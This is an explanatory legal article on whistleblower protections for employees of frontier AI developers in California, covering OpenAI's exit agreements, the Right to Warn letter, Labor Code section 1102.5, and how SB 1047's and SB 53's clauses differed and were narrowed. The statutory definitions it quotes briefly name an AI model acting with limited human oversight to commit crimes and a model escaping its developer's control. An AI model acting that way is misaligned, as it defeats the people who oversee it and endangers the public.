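# Whistleblower protection in California's frontier AI laws, from SB 1047 to SB 53

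## Why AI employees sought legal protection, and what California law already gave them

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, regulates the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Much of the act requires these companies to publish safety documents and report serious incidents to the state. It also amends the Labor Code to forbid them from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the act. SB 53 followed SB 1047, a broader bill that also had a whistleblower clause. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both bills, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

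A whistleblower is someone inside an organization who reports wrongdoing or danger there. A *protected disclosure* is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. *Retaliation* is a dismissal, demotion or other loss that the employer imposes because of the report. For example, a bookkeeper who tells a state agency that her firm withholds overtime pay makes a protected disclosure, and the firm retaliates if it demotes her for it. Such rules matter because most American employment is "at will", which means the employer may end it for a bad reason or no reason, unless a statute or a settled public policy rules that reason out. An employee whose report falls outside the statute may have no legal claim, even if her grievance is real.

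### The exit agreements and the open letter

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an unusually strict agreement. According to a passage of the article that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the agreement banned them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their *vested equity*, the stake in the company they had already earned by working there. Piper wrote that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

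Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement at length. Vox then obtained internal documents that, according to Gizmodo, bore the signatures of Altman and other senior executives and cast doubt on his reply. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled their vested units and would not do so. CNBC reported that it also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people who had signed one, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) included an apology from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer.

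What Altman knew remains in dispute, but he conceded that the provision had been in the exit papers. It could discourage people from speaking out even if OpenAI never used it. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, testified at a US Senate hearing that September. According to the San Francisco Public Press, he said departing employees stood to lose all their equity unless they agreed not to criticize the company or reveal the agreement.

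On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name, including Saunders, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, and the other six, four of them still at OpenAI, signed anonymously. The letter argued that AI companies hold much private information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments. It said that employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. The signatories also accused OpenAI of hardball tactics over the exit agreements, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

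The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- to neither make nor enforce agreements that ban risk-related criticism, and to take away no vested benefit because of it;
- to set up an anonymous route for concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- to let staff raise such concerns in public, with due protection for trade secrets;
- to refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

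The letter's signers accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. These were all requests, and a company could ignore them without breaking any rule. The letter also claimed that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". For employees in California, including much of OpenAI's staff, that claim can be checked against a single section of the Labor Code.

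### What section 1102.5 covers

Section 1102.5 is California's general whistleblower law, and it applies to employees in every industry. FindLaw carries its text as of 1 January 2025.

An employee is protected only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the information she reports reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or noncompliance with a local, state or federal rule or regulation. She need not be right. CDF Labor Law's *Mistaken Legal Theory Still Triggers Whistleblower Protection* (2025) describes a case in which the California Court of Appeal sided with a worker who had misread the state's equal-pay law.

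Section 1102.5 also requires the employee to report to a government or law enforcement agency (the state Attorney General runs a hotline), to a supervisor or anyone else with authority over her, or to a colleague who has the power to look into the breach or put it right. Testimony to a public body holding an inquiry also counts. The statute does not list journalists or the general public, so it would not cover the public warnings that the letter's signatories wanted to protect, even where a company had broken the law.

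Employers may not retaliate against an employee for such a report, or because they believe she has made or may make one, so a company that dismisses a suspected informant before she has contacted anybody also breaks the law. They may not adopt or enforce a policy that prevents these disclosures. They may not punish an employee for reports she made in a previous job, or for what a member of her family reported. They also may not punish her for refusing to take part in something illegal. According to the notes to the model jury instruction for these cases, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2024), the activity she refused must actually be unlawful, which the judge decides, so a reasonable mistake about its legality does not protect her.

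Under the same instruction, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant was her employer and that she made the disclosure, or that the employer thought she had or might. She must also show that she had reasonable cause to believe the disclosure revealed a breach of law. Finally, she must prove that the employer dismissed her or took some other adverse action, that the disclosure was at least one factor in that decision, and that she suffered harm as a result. The adverse action must materially affect the terms or conditions of her job, so petty slights do not count. If she proves all this, the employer must justify its action under a demanding standard of proof.

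Within those limits, the section's protection is broad. It covers a disclosure whatever the employee's motive, even if the employer already knew about the problem or reporting such problems is part of the employee's job. The coverage of job duties matters at AI companies because the people most likely to find something wrong with a model are those whose work is to look for it.

An exception in subdivision (g) could affect AI staff in particular. The section does not apply to an employer's policies that protect trade secrets, or to action against employees who violate the confidentiality of those secrets. Most of what a safety researcher knows about an unreleased model may be material that her employer would call a trade secret. If she includes such details when she reports an actual breach of law, the company could argue that the section does not protect her.

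### Contractors

All of these protections cover only employees. The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a workplace notice, describes employees as "the protected class of individuals". Advocate's *The profound potency of Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*, an article for trial lawyers, states that independent contractors have no protection under the statute.

That statement refers to *Bennett v. Rancho California Water District*, a 2019 decision of the California Court of Appeal. Bennett worked for the water district as a contractor. He believed that it was labeling people as contractors when they did employees' work, in order to avoid taxes and benefits. In August 2012 the district told him that it was ending his agreement, and he sued under section 1102.5. The trial judge treated Bennett's status as settled because an administrative judge had found, in a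 dispute over his state pension, that he was an employee. The Court of Appeal reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. The district had the burden of proof in the pension case, but under section 1102.5 Bennett had to prove that he was an employee, as Horvitz & Levy's *Bennett v. Rancho California Water District* explains (the firm represented the district). The court did not rule that he was a contractor, but seven years after losing the work, he still had to prove his status at trial before the reason he lost it could matter.

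AI companies rely on outsiders for work that reveals dangers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* cites safety evaluations, including *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to see what harm they can make it do. The Public Press reports, without giving figures, that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry.

The Institute says the statute doesn't cover contractors, though it allows that someone who works full-time for a single company on a long-term contract could argue in court that she is an employee. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code also counts a "client employer", a business that takes on workers through a labor contractor, as an employer, so staff from a temp agency may have a claim against the AI company where they work. Mislabeled contractors have an argument too. According to Public.Law's copy of *Labor Code section 2775*, a person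 who works for pay is an employee for the purposes of the code unless the hiring company proves otherwise, including that the worker is free from its control. California adopted that test in September 2019, too late for Bennett, whose agreement had ended in 2012. It is unclear how far the test displaces the *Bennett* rule, and the 2024 jury instruction still quotes *Bennett* for the point that plaintiffs must prove their employment status.

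Some evaluators are independent, such as a small firm with several clients that tests a model before release. The firm's employees can sue it if it punishes them for reporting the AI company, because courts have read section 1102.5 to cover reports about lawbreaking by third parties. The firm itself has no such claim if the AI company declines to hire it again.

### Dangers that break no law

The letter's signatories had pointed to the other gap, and the text of the jury instruction supports them. Under an optional passage, reports of policies that an employee believes are "merely unwise, wasteful, gross misconduct, or the like" are not protected. The employee must reasonably believe that the policy violates a statute, rule or regulation.

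A dispute at two California high schools shows how hard that line can be. In the spring of 2000, James Carter, a teacher and basketball coach, learned that the football coach had advised a student to gain weight by drinking protein shakes containing creatine, a lawful supplement. The student had kidney problems and spent time in the hospital. Carter told the athletic director, who took no action. Carter then took a probationary post in another district, at a school where the football coach's wife was about to become interim principal. In 2002 that district declined to keep him on. A jury found that his report was a motivating reason for the decision and set his damages at $1,185,258.

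Irion (2007) wrote the appeal court's opinion overturning the award in *Carter v. Escondido Union High School District*. She said the district's decision may have been "arbitrary, misguided and petty", but no law barred a coach from recommending creatine. Carter's report had therefore disclosed no violation, and neither section 1102.5 nor any other statute supported his claim. She added that he had acted out of concern for the student, without thinking that anyone had broken the law.

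Parts of that reasoning are out of date. The version of section 1102.5 that Irion quoted covered only reports to government and law enforcement agencies. The current text also covers reports to a supervisor or to another employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation, and jurors now disregard the employee's motive for reporting. Carter would still lose, because creatine was legal.

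An engineer who told her manager in early 2024 that a new model might help an amateur make a pathogen had little legal protection unless she could point to a law that the company was breaking. The organizations that sponsored SB 53 based their case on this gap. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they argued that a safety hazard in an older industry will usually violate some regulation, so existing law protects the person who reports it. They said AI was "nearly unregulated", so dangerous conduct there might be legal. Employees of AI companies who reported fraud or unpaid wages did have the same protection as anyone else.

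Californian courts had reasons for protecting only reports of illegal conduct. Irion cited an earlier ruling against a teacher who had complained to a supervisor about colleagues' behavior. The judges feared that protecting every internal complaint would put courts in charge of everyday management and create "a legion of undeserving protected 'whistleblowers'". Employers also need to know in advance which decisions can get them sued. These are good arguments against letting judges decide case by case which dangers count, but they are much weaker against a legislature that specifies the dangers in law. California had already done this for hospitals. The Public Press notes that state health care law protects people who report unsafe conditions even where no law has been broken. According to the Institute, New York protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety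 in general.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener tried to close both gaps for AI workers in SB 1047. SB 53 became law about a year after that bill was vetoed.

- **September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047, whose whistleblower clause would have covered contractors as well as employees.
- **8 April 2025:** The Senate Judiciary Committee hears SB 53, then a much shorter bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.
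- **June 2025:** An expert group that Newsom commissioned after the veto publishes its report and recommends protection for employees, contractors and third parties.
- **2–5 September 2025:** Late amendments narrow both the group of protected workers and the dangers they may report.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.

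## The whistleblower clause of the vetoed SB 1047

SB 1047 was mainly a safety bill. It would have required the developers of the largest AI models to write and follow a safety protocol, to keep the ability to shut their models down, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Its whistleblower clause was a single section, 22607, in a chapter the bill would have added to the Business and Professions Code. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) gives the enrolled text, the version that both houses passed at the end of August 2024 and sent to the governor.

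### Who had to obey the clause, and whom it protected

The clause applied to any developer of a *covered model*, and to the developer's contractors and subcontractors. A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, priced at average market rates for cloud computing. A company could also become a developer by *fine-tuning* a covered model, or training it further on new data, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the cost thresholds.

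These thresholds were high for 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, estimated that a covered model would take roughly ten times as much computing power as any existing model. If that was right, the clause would have applied to no company at first, and then to each company when it trained its first model of that size.

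The clause took its basic definition of "employee" from section 1132.4 of the Labor Code and added contractors, subcontractors, unpaid advisors and corporate officers. The advisors had to be involved with "assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm" from covered models, and the wording leaves it unclear whether contractors did too. Ordinary employees did not have to do such work, so an accountant who came across evidence of danger would have had the same protection as a safety researcher.

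The clause would have closed much of the gap that left Bennett arguing about his status under section 1102.5. A freelance red-teamer would not have had to prove that she was an employee, because the definition explicitly included contractors. The clause would also have protected a testing firm's staff, because the firm, as a contractor, would have been forbidden to retaliate. It is less clear whether a developer could have stopped hiring a testing firm that had reported it to the state. The definition seems to include the firm, but the clause did not specify what counted as retaliation.

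### What an employee could report

An employee needed reasonable cause to believe that her information showed either a breach of the bill's safety duties or a serious danger.

The safety duties were those in section 22603. One was to carry out the safety protocol as written, so if a company skipped a test its protocol promised, its staff would have had a violation to report. Another was to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training). The safety duties did not include the bill's separate rules for operators of large computing clusters.

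The clause also protected a report of an unreasonable risk that an AI model would cause critical harm or materially help to bring it about, even where the employer had broken no law. James Carter lost his case because creatine was legal. An employer could not have used that defense here. The bill defined critical harm as any of the following, if a covered model or a version of one caused or materially enabled it:

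- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
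- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties" or "unreasonable risk", but it excluded some harms, including any that resulted from information an ordinary person could reasonably find without the model. The engineer who feared that a new model might help an amateur make a pathogen would therefore have needed grounds to believe that the model offered help the amateur could not easily get elsewhere.

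Section 22603 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation. A report that a covered model already on the market was dangerous would therefore usually have been a report of a violation too. The protection for reporting dangers that broke no law would have mattered most while a covered model was still in training or testing, when a developer could take reasonable care and still end up with a dangerous model. It would also have mattered for smaller models, because the clause expressly included models below the thresholds.

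The drafting for smaller models was faulty, however. The bill defined critical harm as harm that a *covered* model caused or enabled, so on a literal reading a smaller model could not cause critical harm. A court would probably have rejected that reading, because it would make the express mention of smaller models meaningless and the bill called for liberal construction. An employer's lawyers could still have made the argument, and the employee would have had to answer it.

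### Where a report could go

The clause would have protected reports to California's Attorney General or to its Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law, but not reports to journalists, members of Congress or outside experts. The bill left the protections of Section 1102.5 intact, so an employee who told a manager about a breach of law would still have been protected.

The clause would have barred developers and their contractors from preventing these reports through terms of employment, or by trying to enforce such terms. That would have limited the broad confidentiality agreements that the Right to Warn signatories complained about, though only for reports to the two officials. Unlike section 1102.5, the clause had no exception for trade secrets, so an employee could apparently have handed over test results for an unreleased model. It did not mention former employees, which leaves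 some doubt about how much it would have helped people who had signed exit agreements like OpenAI's.

Either official could pass a complaint to the governor or publish it, in full or in summary, after concluding that doing so would serve the public interest. Before publishing, the official had to remove confidential information and anything likely to pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. The public could have learned of a danger this way, but the employee had no protection if she went to the press herself. The clause did not require the official to ask for her consent. On a small safety team, a summary that left out her name might still have identified her to her colleagues.

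### The anonymous channel and the notice

The bill also required every developer of a covered model to run a reasonable internal process for employees to report concerns anonymously. An employee using it needed only a good-faith belief, a lower standard than reasonable cause because it depends more on her honesty than on the strength of her evidence. She could report a breach of section 22603 or any other law, false or misleading statements about the safety protocol, or a failure to tell employees about known risks.

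At least once a month, the developer had to update the person who made an anonymous report on its investigation and response, so it needed a way to contact that person without knowing their name. At least once a quarter, it had to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone whose conduct was in question. It had to keep the records for seven years. Employees of contractors and subcontractors who worked on covered models could use the same channel.

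People who used the internal reporting channel had weaker protection than it seemed. The clause forbade retaliation for disclosures to the two state officials, but did not repeat that ban for internal reports. It required developers to give contractors' staff the same "protections against retaliation" that their own employees had, which suggests that the drafters assumed some protection already existed. Section 1102.5 did protect employees who reported lawbreaking. But an employee who complained that the company had hidden a known but lawful risk from its staff would have had to argue that a channel is not "reasonable" if the company punishes people for using it.

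Developers had to give clear notice of these rights to everyone working on covered models. The bill presumed that a developer had complied if it posted a notice in all its workplaces and gave an equivalent one to new and remote staff. Alternatively, it could send written notice every year and make sure all employees acknowledged it.

### What happened if an employer broke the rules

An employee harmed by a breach of the clause could have asked a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the dispute continues. A judge might, for example, have ordered a company to reinstate a dismissed engineer until trial.

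SB 1047 did not expressly let employees sue for damages. An employee who reported a breach of law to the Attorney General would have had a claim under Labor Code section 1102.5. But if the danger she reported broke no law, she would have had to rely on a lawsuit by the Attorney General or on the general rule against firings that violate public policy, which might not have protected a contractor.

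The Attorney General could sue for damages, including punitive damages, and for attorneys' fees. The fixed penalty for retaliation was the ordinary one in section 1102.5. Developers faced much larger penalties for breaches that caused death or property damage. The maximum for a first violation was 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. The maximum for later violations was 30 percent.

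### How the clause grew during 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists eleven later versions. According to a June summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the clause applied only to developers and protected employees only if they told the Attorney General that the developer was out of compliance. The clause already included the duty to give notice and the power to publish complaints. The committee's short summary did not mention an anonymous channel, though it may have left that out.

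The committee began its analysis with the opening paragraphs of the Right to Warn letter, and noted that Wiener had committed to keep working with the committee on the whistleblower protections. By 22 August the clause applied to contractors and subcontractors, the Labor Commissioner could receive reports, and employees could report a danger even if it involved no violation of the law.

Amendments to the definition of critical harm also changed what employees could report. In June the category for autonomous models covered only conduct that would be a serious or violent felony. The final text extended it to any crime in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The amendments also narrowed the cyberattack category to attacks that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for.

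Not all summaries reflected these changes. On 18 September the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto wrote in *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions* (2024) that developers would need to prove, before training, that their models would not enable "hazardous capabilities". The enrolled bill instead referred to critical harm and required developers to take reasonable care. An employee who relied on the firm's description could have misjudged what counted as a breach.

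### Supporters and opponents

The advocacy groups that sponsored the bill said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* that more than 120 employees at frontier AI companies supported it, about nine times the number who had signed the Right to Warn letter (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024). The groups did not break the figure down by company or report what these employees thought of the whistleblower clause. They also offered journalists interviews with three former OpenAI employees, including William Saunders, who had signed the letter.

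OpenAI opposed the bill. According to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, two former OpenAI employees wrote to Newsom that the company was fighting requirements it mostly claimed to follow voluntarily. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterized its position. Anthropic said it believed the bill was good on balance. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it, and eight of California's 52 members of Congress signed a letter saying the bill would bring the state's economy "unnecessary risks" for little gain in public safety.

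These objections were to the bill as a whole. A company could have objected more narrowly that the whistleblower clause's "unreasonable risk" standard was too vague for a technology whose dangers experts dispute. The high thresholds for critical harm partly answer that objection. The judges cited in Carter's case had also worried about protecting everyday arguments with a manager, but the clause protected only reports to state officials.

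### The veto

Newsom returned the bill unsigned on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. Because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, it could give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also complained that it did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

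Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only law might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill.

Newsom did not mention the whistleblower clause, and neither did Wiener or the sponsors in the statements they released that day. Newsom's silence does not prove that he approved of the clause. A California governor can strike individual spending items from a bill but must otherwise accept or reject all of it, so Newsom did not need to take a position on each part.

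Newsom's main objection, that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, applied only partly to the whistleblower clause. Setting aside the flaw in the definition of critical harm, employees of a covered developer could have reported a dangerous small model. But the clause would not have applied to a company that trained only small, specialized models, however dangerous they were.

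## How SB 53's clause was drafted and narrowed in 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, a little over three months after the veto. He left out SB 1047's safety protocols, shutdown rules and audits, but kept a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and a whistleblower clause, which he placed in the Labor Code. The clause grew until July, when Wiener attached it to a new set of transparency rules, and was narrowed in the last days of the session.

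### The March version

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the text as Wiener amended it on 27 March. That version covered any developer that had trained a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data) using computing power worth at least $100 million at market prices. It dropped SB 1047's additional requirement of a minimum number of computing operations. The ban on retaliation also no longer applied to a developer's contractors.

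An employee could report a "critical risk". The bill defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a foundation model would result in the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 had used the undefined phrase "mass casualties" and a damage threshold of $500 million. The harm had to come about in one of four ways:

- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
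- a cyberattack;
- conduct by a model, with limited human intervention, that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

An employee could also report false or misleading statements about how the developer managed critical risk. The clause did not cover breaches of safety rules, because the bill did not yet contain any.

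The definition of "employee" was badly drafted. It included contractors who worked on the risk of "critical harm from covered models", two terms that SB 1047 had defined and SB 53 did not. It then defined a contractor as a firm, its responsible managing officer, and any managers the Labor Commissioner had found personally responsible for willfully violating the chapter. That wording would suit a rule about liability, but here it protected people who had broken the whistleblower law and left unclear whether freelance red-teamers were protected.

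In other respects the March text was better for employees than SB 1047. It protected reports to federal authorities and to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, while SB 1047 had protected reports only to two state officials. The March text removed one of those officials, the Labor Commissioner. It also let courts award attorney's fees to employees who won, and it adopted the contributing-factor test of section 1102.5, under which the report need only be one factor in the punishment.

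Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In a letter the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted for its hearing on 8 April, they argued that AI companies' confidentiality agreements often restrict nearly every disclosure the law does not expressly protect, and so could keep an employee from reporting a safety concern even to the government. They also wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes, so requiring them would only codify an emerging norm. The committee had received no timely opposition. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 and sent it to the Assembly.

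### What the governor's experts advised

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025.

The group observed that whistleblower protection usually depends on the subject of the report and on whether the employee followed the established procedure. It found that many existing laws concentrate on violations of law. These laws miss cases such as a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy, which may be dangerous but legal. The group wrote that policymakers "may consider" covering a broader range of activities, and pointed to the "good faith" reporting of risks in cybersecurity as a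 model.

According to the San Francisco Public Press, the group also recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees, because this would bring "stronger accountability benefits". "Recommended" may be too strong, since the passage on subject matter, at least, is cautious advice that a legislature could decline without contradicting the report.

The group had invited comments on a draft in March 2025. The comments that the Assembly's analysts later cited were about outside evaluation of AI models, not whistleblowing. Respondents said that the field was immature and lacked agreed standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to the models they were meant to test. This matters for whistleblowing too, because an evaluator who needs a company's permission to see its model has a reason not to report that company to the state.

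### July: a wider clause

On 8 July Wiener amended the bill to add the transparency chapter, which required developers to write, implement and publish a safety protocol. This made the group's example, a company ignoring its own safety policy, a breach of law that an employee could report. Wiener did not adopt the good-faith standard for protected disclosures, which still required reasonable cause. Good faith was enough only for the anonymous internal channel, as in SB 1047.

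The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes how the clause had changed. "Critical risk" became "catastrophic risk", and a developer's activities now had only to "materially contribute" to the harm, whereas the March text had required that they result in it. The July text also protected reports to a supervisor. It extended the March text's ban on rules and policies that blocked disclosures to cover contracts, which would include exit agreements like OpenAI's.

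Wiener also fixed the definition of "employee" to cover anyone who performed services for an employer, including corporate officers. It expressly included freelancers, agency workers, unpaid advisors and board members if they were involved in assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risk. Ordinary employees were covered whether or not they did such work.

A separate provision covered organizations that supplied goods or services for assessing or managing catastrophic risk. A developer could not use a contract or policy to stop such a firm or its staff from reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the transparency chapter to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. This provision was weaker than the one for employees because it did not mention retaliation. A testing company could have reported its client to the state despite a confidentiality agreement,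 but the client could apparently have declined to hire it again.

The committee's amendments, which Wiener accepted, made two changes that affected whistleblowers. They lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. They also redefined a "large developer", the only kind of company the bill then regulated, as one with more than $100 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The committee wanted to spare smaller startups, but the whistleblower clause used the same definition, so the ban on retaliation would not have covered a startup with a very large model and little revenue.

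The committee passed the bill 10–0. The Assembly Judiciary Committee, which had jurisdiction over the whistleblower provisions, had already passed it 12–0.

### September: a narrower one

The text that became law is dated 5 September 2025. According to the Public Press, the whistleblower provisions were rewritten between 2 and 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill again on 11 September. Its new analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists thirteen ways in which the bill had been narrowed since July "to address opposition concerns". One is "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections", which the analysts said would leave red-teamers and auditors unprotected. The provision for outside suppliers of risk assessment had also been removed.

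The list omitted a change that affected many more people. The clause now protected only a *covered employee*, someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In July the clause would have protected an accountant at an AI company who came across evidence of a catastrophic risk, but in September it protected her only if such work was part of her job.

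In July the theft of a model's weights was a critical safety incident in itself, but by September it counted only if it resulted in death or bodily injury. This amendment changed the reporting rules for companies, but the whistleblower clause now defined protected employees by reference to critical safety incidents. The change therefore also made it less certain whether, for example, an engineer who guards model weights is a covered employee.

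What employees could report changed as well. In July the developer's activities had to "pose a catastrophic risk". Now they had to pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and a catastrophic risk had to be the source of that danger. The definition of catastrophic risk also tightened:

- The harm had to arise from a single incident. The July text had also allowed for a "scheme, or course of conduct".
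- A cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out with no meaningful human oversight. In July it had been enough that a model could assist in one.
- The definition excluded risks from information that was publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed.

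Suppose an engineer learned in testing that a model could guide human hackers through an attack on a power grid. The July text would have treated that as a dangerous capability. Under the September text, she would have to show that the danger fell into another category, because people would be directing the attack.

In one respect, the September text protected more people than the bill as amended in committee in July. It split companies into frontier developers, defined only by computing power, and large frontier developers, which also had revenue of more than $500 million. The ban on retaliation applied to both groups, so it again covered startups that the July revenue test would have exempted. Only large frontier developers had to provide the anonymous internal channel.

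| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 27 March 2025 | 8 July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound** | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million; their contractors and subcontractors | Developers that had trained a model with at least $100 million of computing power | Developers that had trained, or begun to train, a model with over 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, on the same 10^26 test |
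| **Who is protected** | Employees, contractors, subcontractors, unpaid advisors, corporate officers | Employees and corporate officers; contractors and unpaid advisors working on risk, in faulty wording | Employees and corporate officers; contractors, freelancers, agency workers, unpaid advisors and board members working on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing risk of critical safety incidents |
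| **Reportable danger** | Unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm | Critical risk | Catastrophic risk | Specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| **Casualty threshold** | "Mass casualties", undefined | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 100; the committee lowered it to 50 | More than 50 |
| **Recipients** | Attorney General; Labor Commissioner | Attorney General; federal authorities; a colleague with authority to investigate or correct | The same, plus a person with authority over the employee | The same as July, but the colleague must also be a covered employee |
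| **Outside evaluators** | Counted as employees if contractors | Position unclear | Individual contractors counted as employees; firms and their staff protected against gag terms only | Not protected |
| **Internal channel** | Every developer of a covered model | Every developer bound by the bill | Every developer bound by the bill | Large frontier developers only |

Legislators who relied on the official summary for the Assembly's floor vote would not have learned of most of these changes. That summary, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), is marked as covering the text of 5 September, but its list of major provisions describes the clause in the language of March. The list refers to "an employee", "critical risk" and false statements about managing that risk, and does not use the term "covered employee". The analysis did refer readers to the policy committee's fuller account, which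 gives the correct definition.

### The companies' objections

In July the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups wrote to the committee that the whistleblower provisions needed more protection against abuse, which could harm a developer's "trade secrets, intellectual property, and reputation". They thought it would help to protect only people who worked on critical risk, but warned that even this group could include everyone who tested a model or worked on trust and safety. The July text applied this limit to contractors, advisors and board members but not to employees. The September text applied it to employees.

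The coalition also objected to counting contractors as employees, saying this would create "unnecessary risks of misclassification later". A contractor might use the definition to argue that she was an employee for other purposes, such as overtime or benefits. The coalition suggested protecting both employees and contractors under a new term, "covered person". The Legislature instead adopted "covered employee" and dropped contractors.

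Other September changes closely match the July letter. The coalition had objected that the definition of catastrophic risk covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident. It had also asked for exclusions covering publicly available data, contributions that were not material and, apparently, federal operations (the letter as printed has "federation operation"). The final text drops the phrase and includes all three exclusions. The coalition had also asked the Legislature to exclude blackmail and theft by deception, but the enacted definition still includes extortion and theft by false pretense.

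In September the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still objected to the narrower clause, writing that the bill would rewrite California's "already robust" whistleblower law for just one industry. They argued that existing law ties protection to illegal acts to draw a clear line, and that researchers working on new technology may reasonably disagree about what is dangerous. They called the phrase "specific and substantial danger" inherently subjective.

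The worry about clear lines is serious, and the judges who ruled against teachers in earlier cases had a similar concern. The associations' claim that current law already covers AI safety is much weaker. They cited section 6310 of the Labor Code, which by their own description protects reports of unsafe working conditions or practices, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen is not a workplace hazard in that sense. They also cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health or safety, but its main protection for employees of public companies covers reports of fraud and violations of securities rules.

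Encode, one of the sponsors, has given the fullest account of the negotiations. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the publicity and economic harm that could follow if the law shielded insiders who revealed proprietary information. He said that if too many people have access to the protections, the number who might use them unfairly "goes really high". He said the sponsors had tried to balance protecting the public against the labs' concerns about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes.

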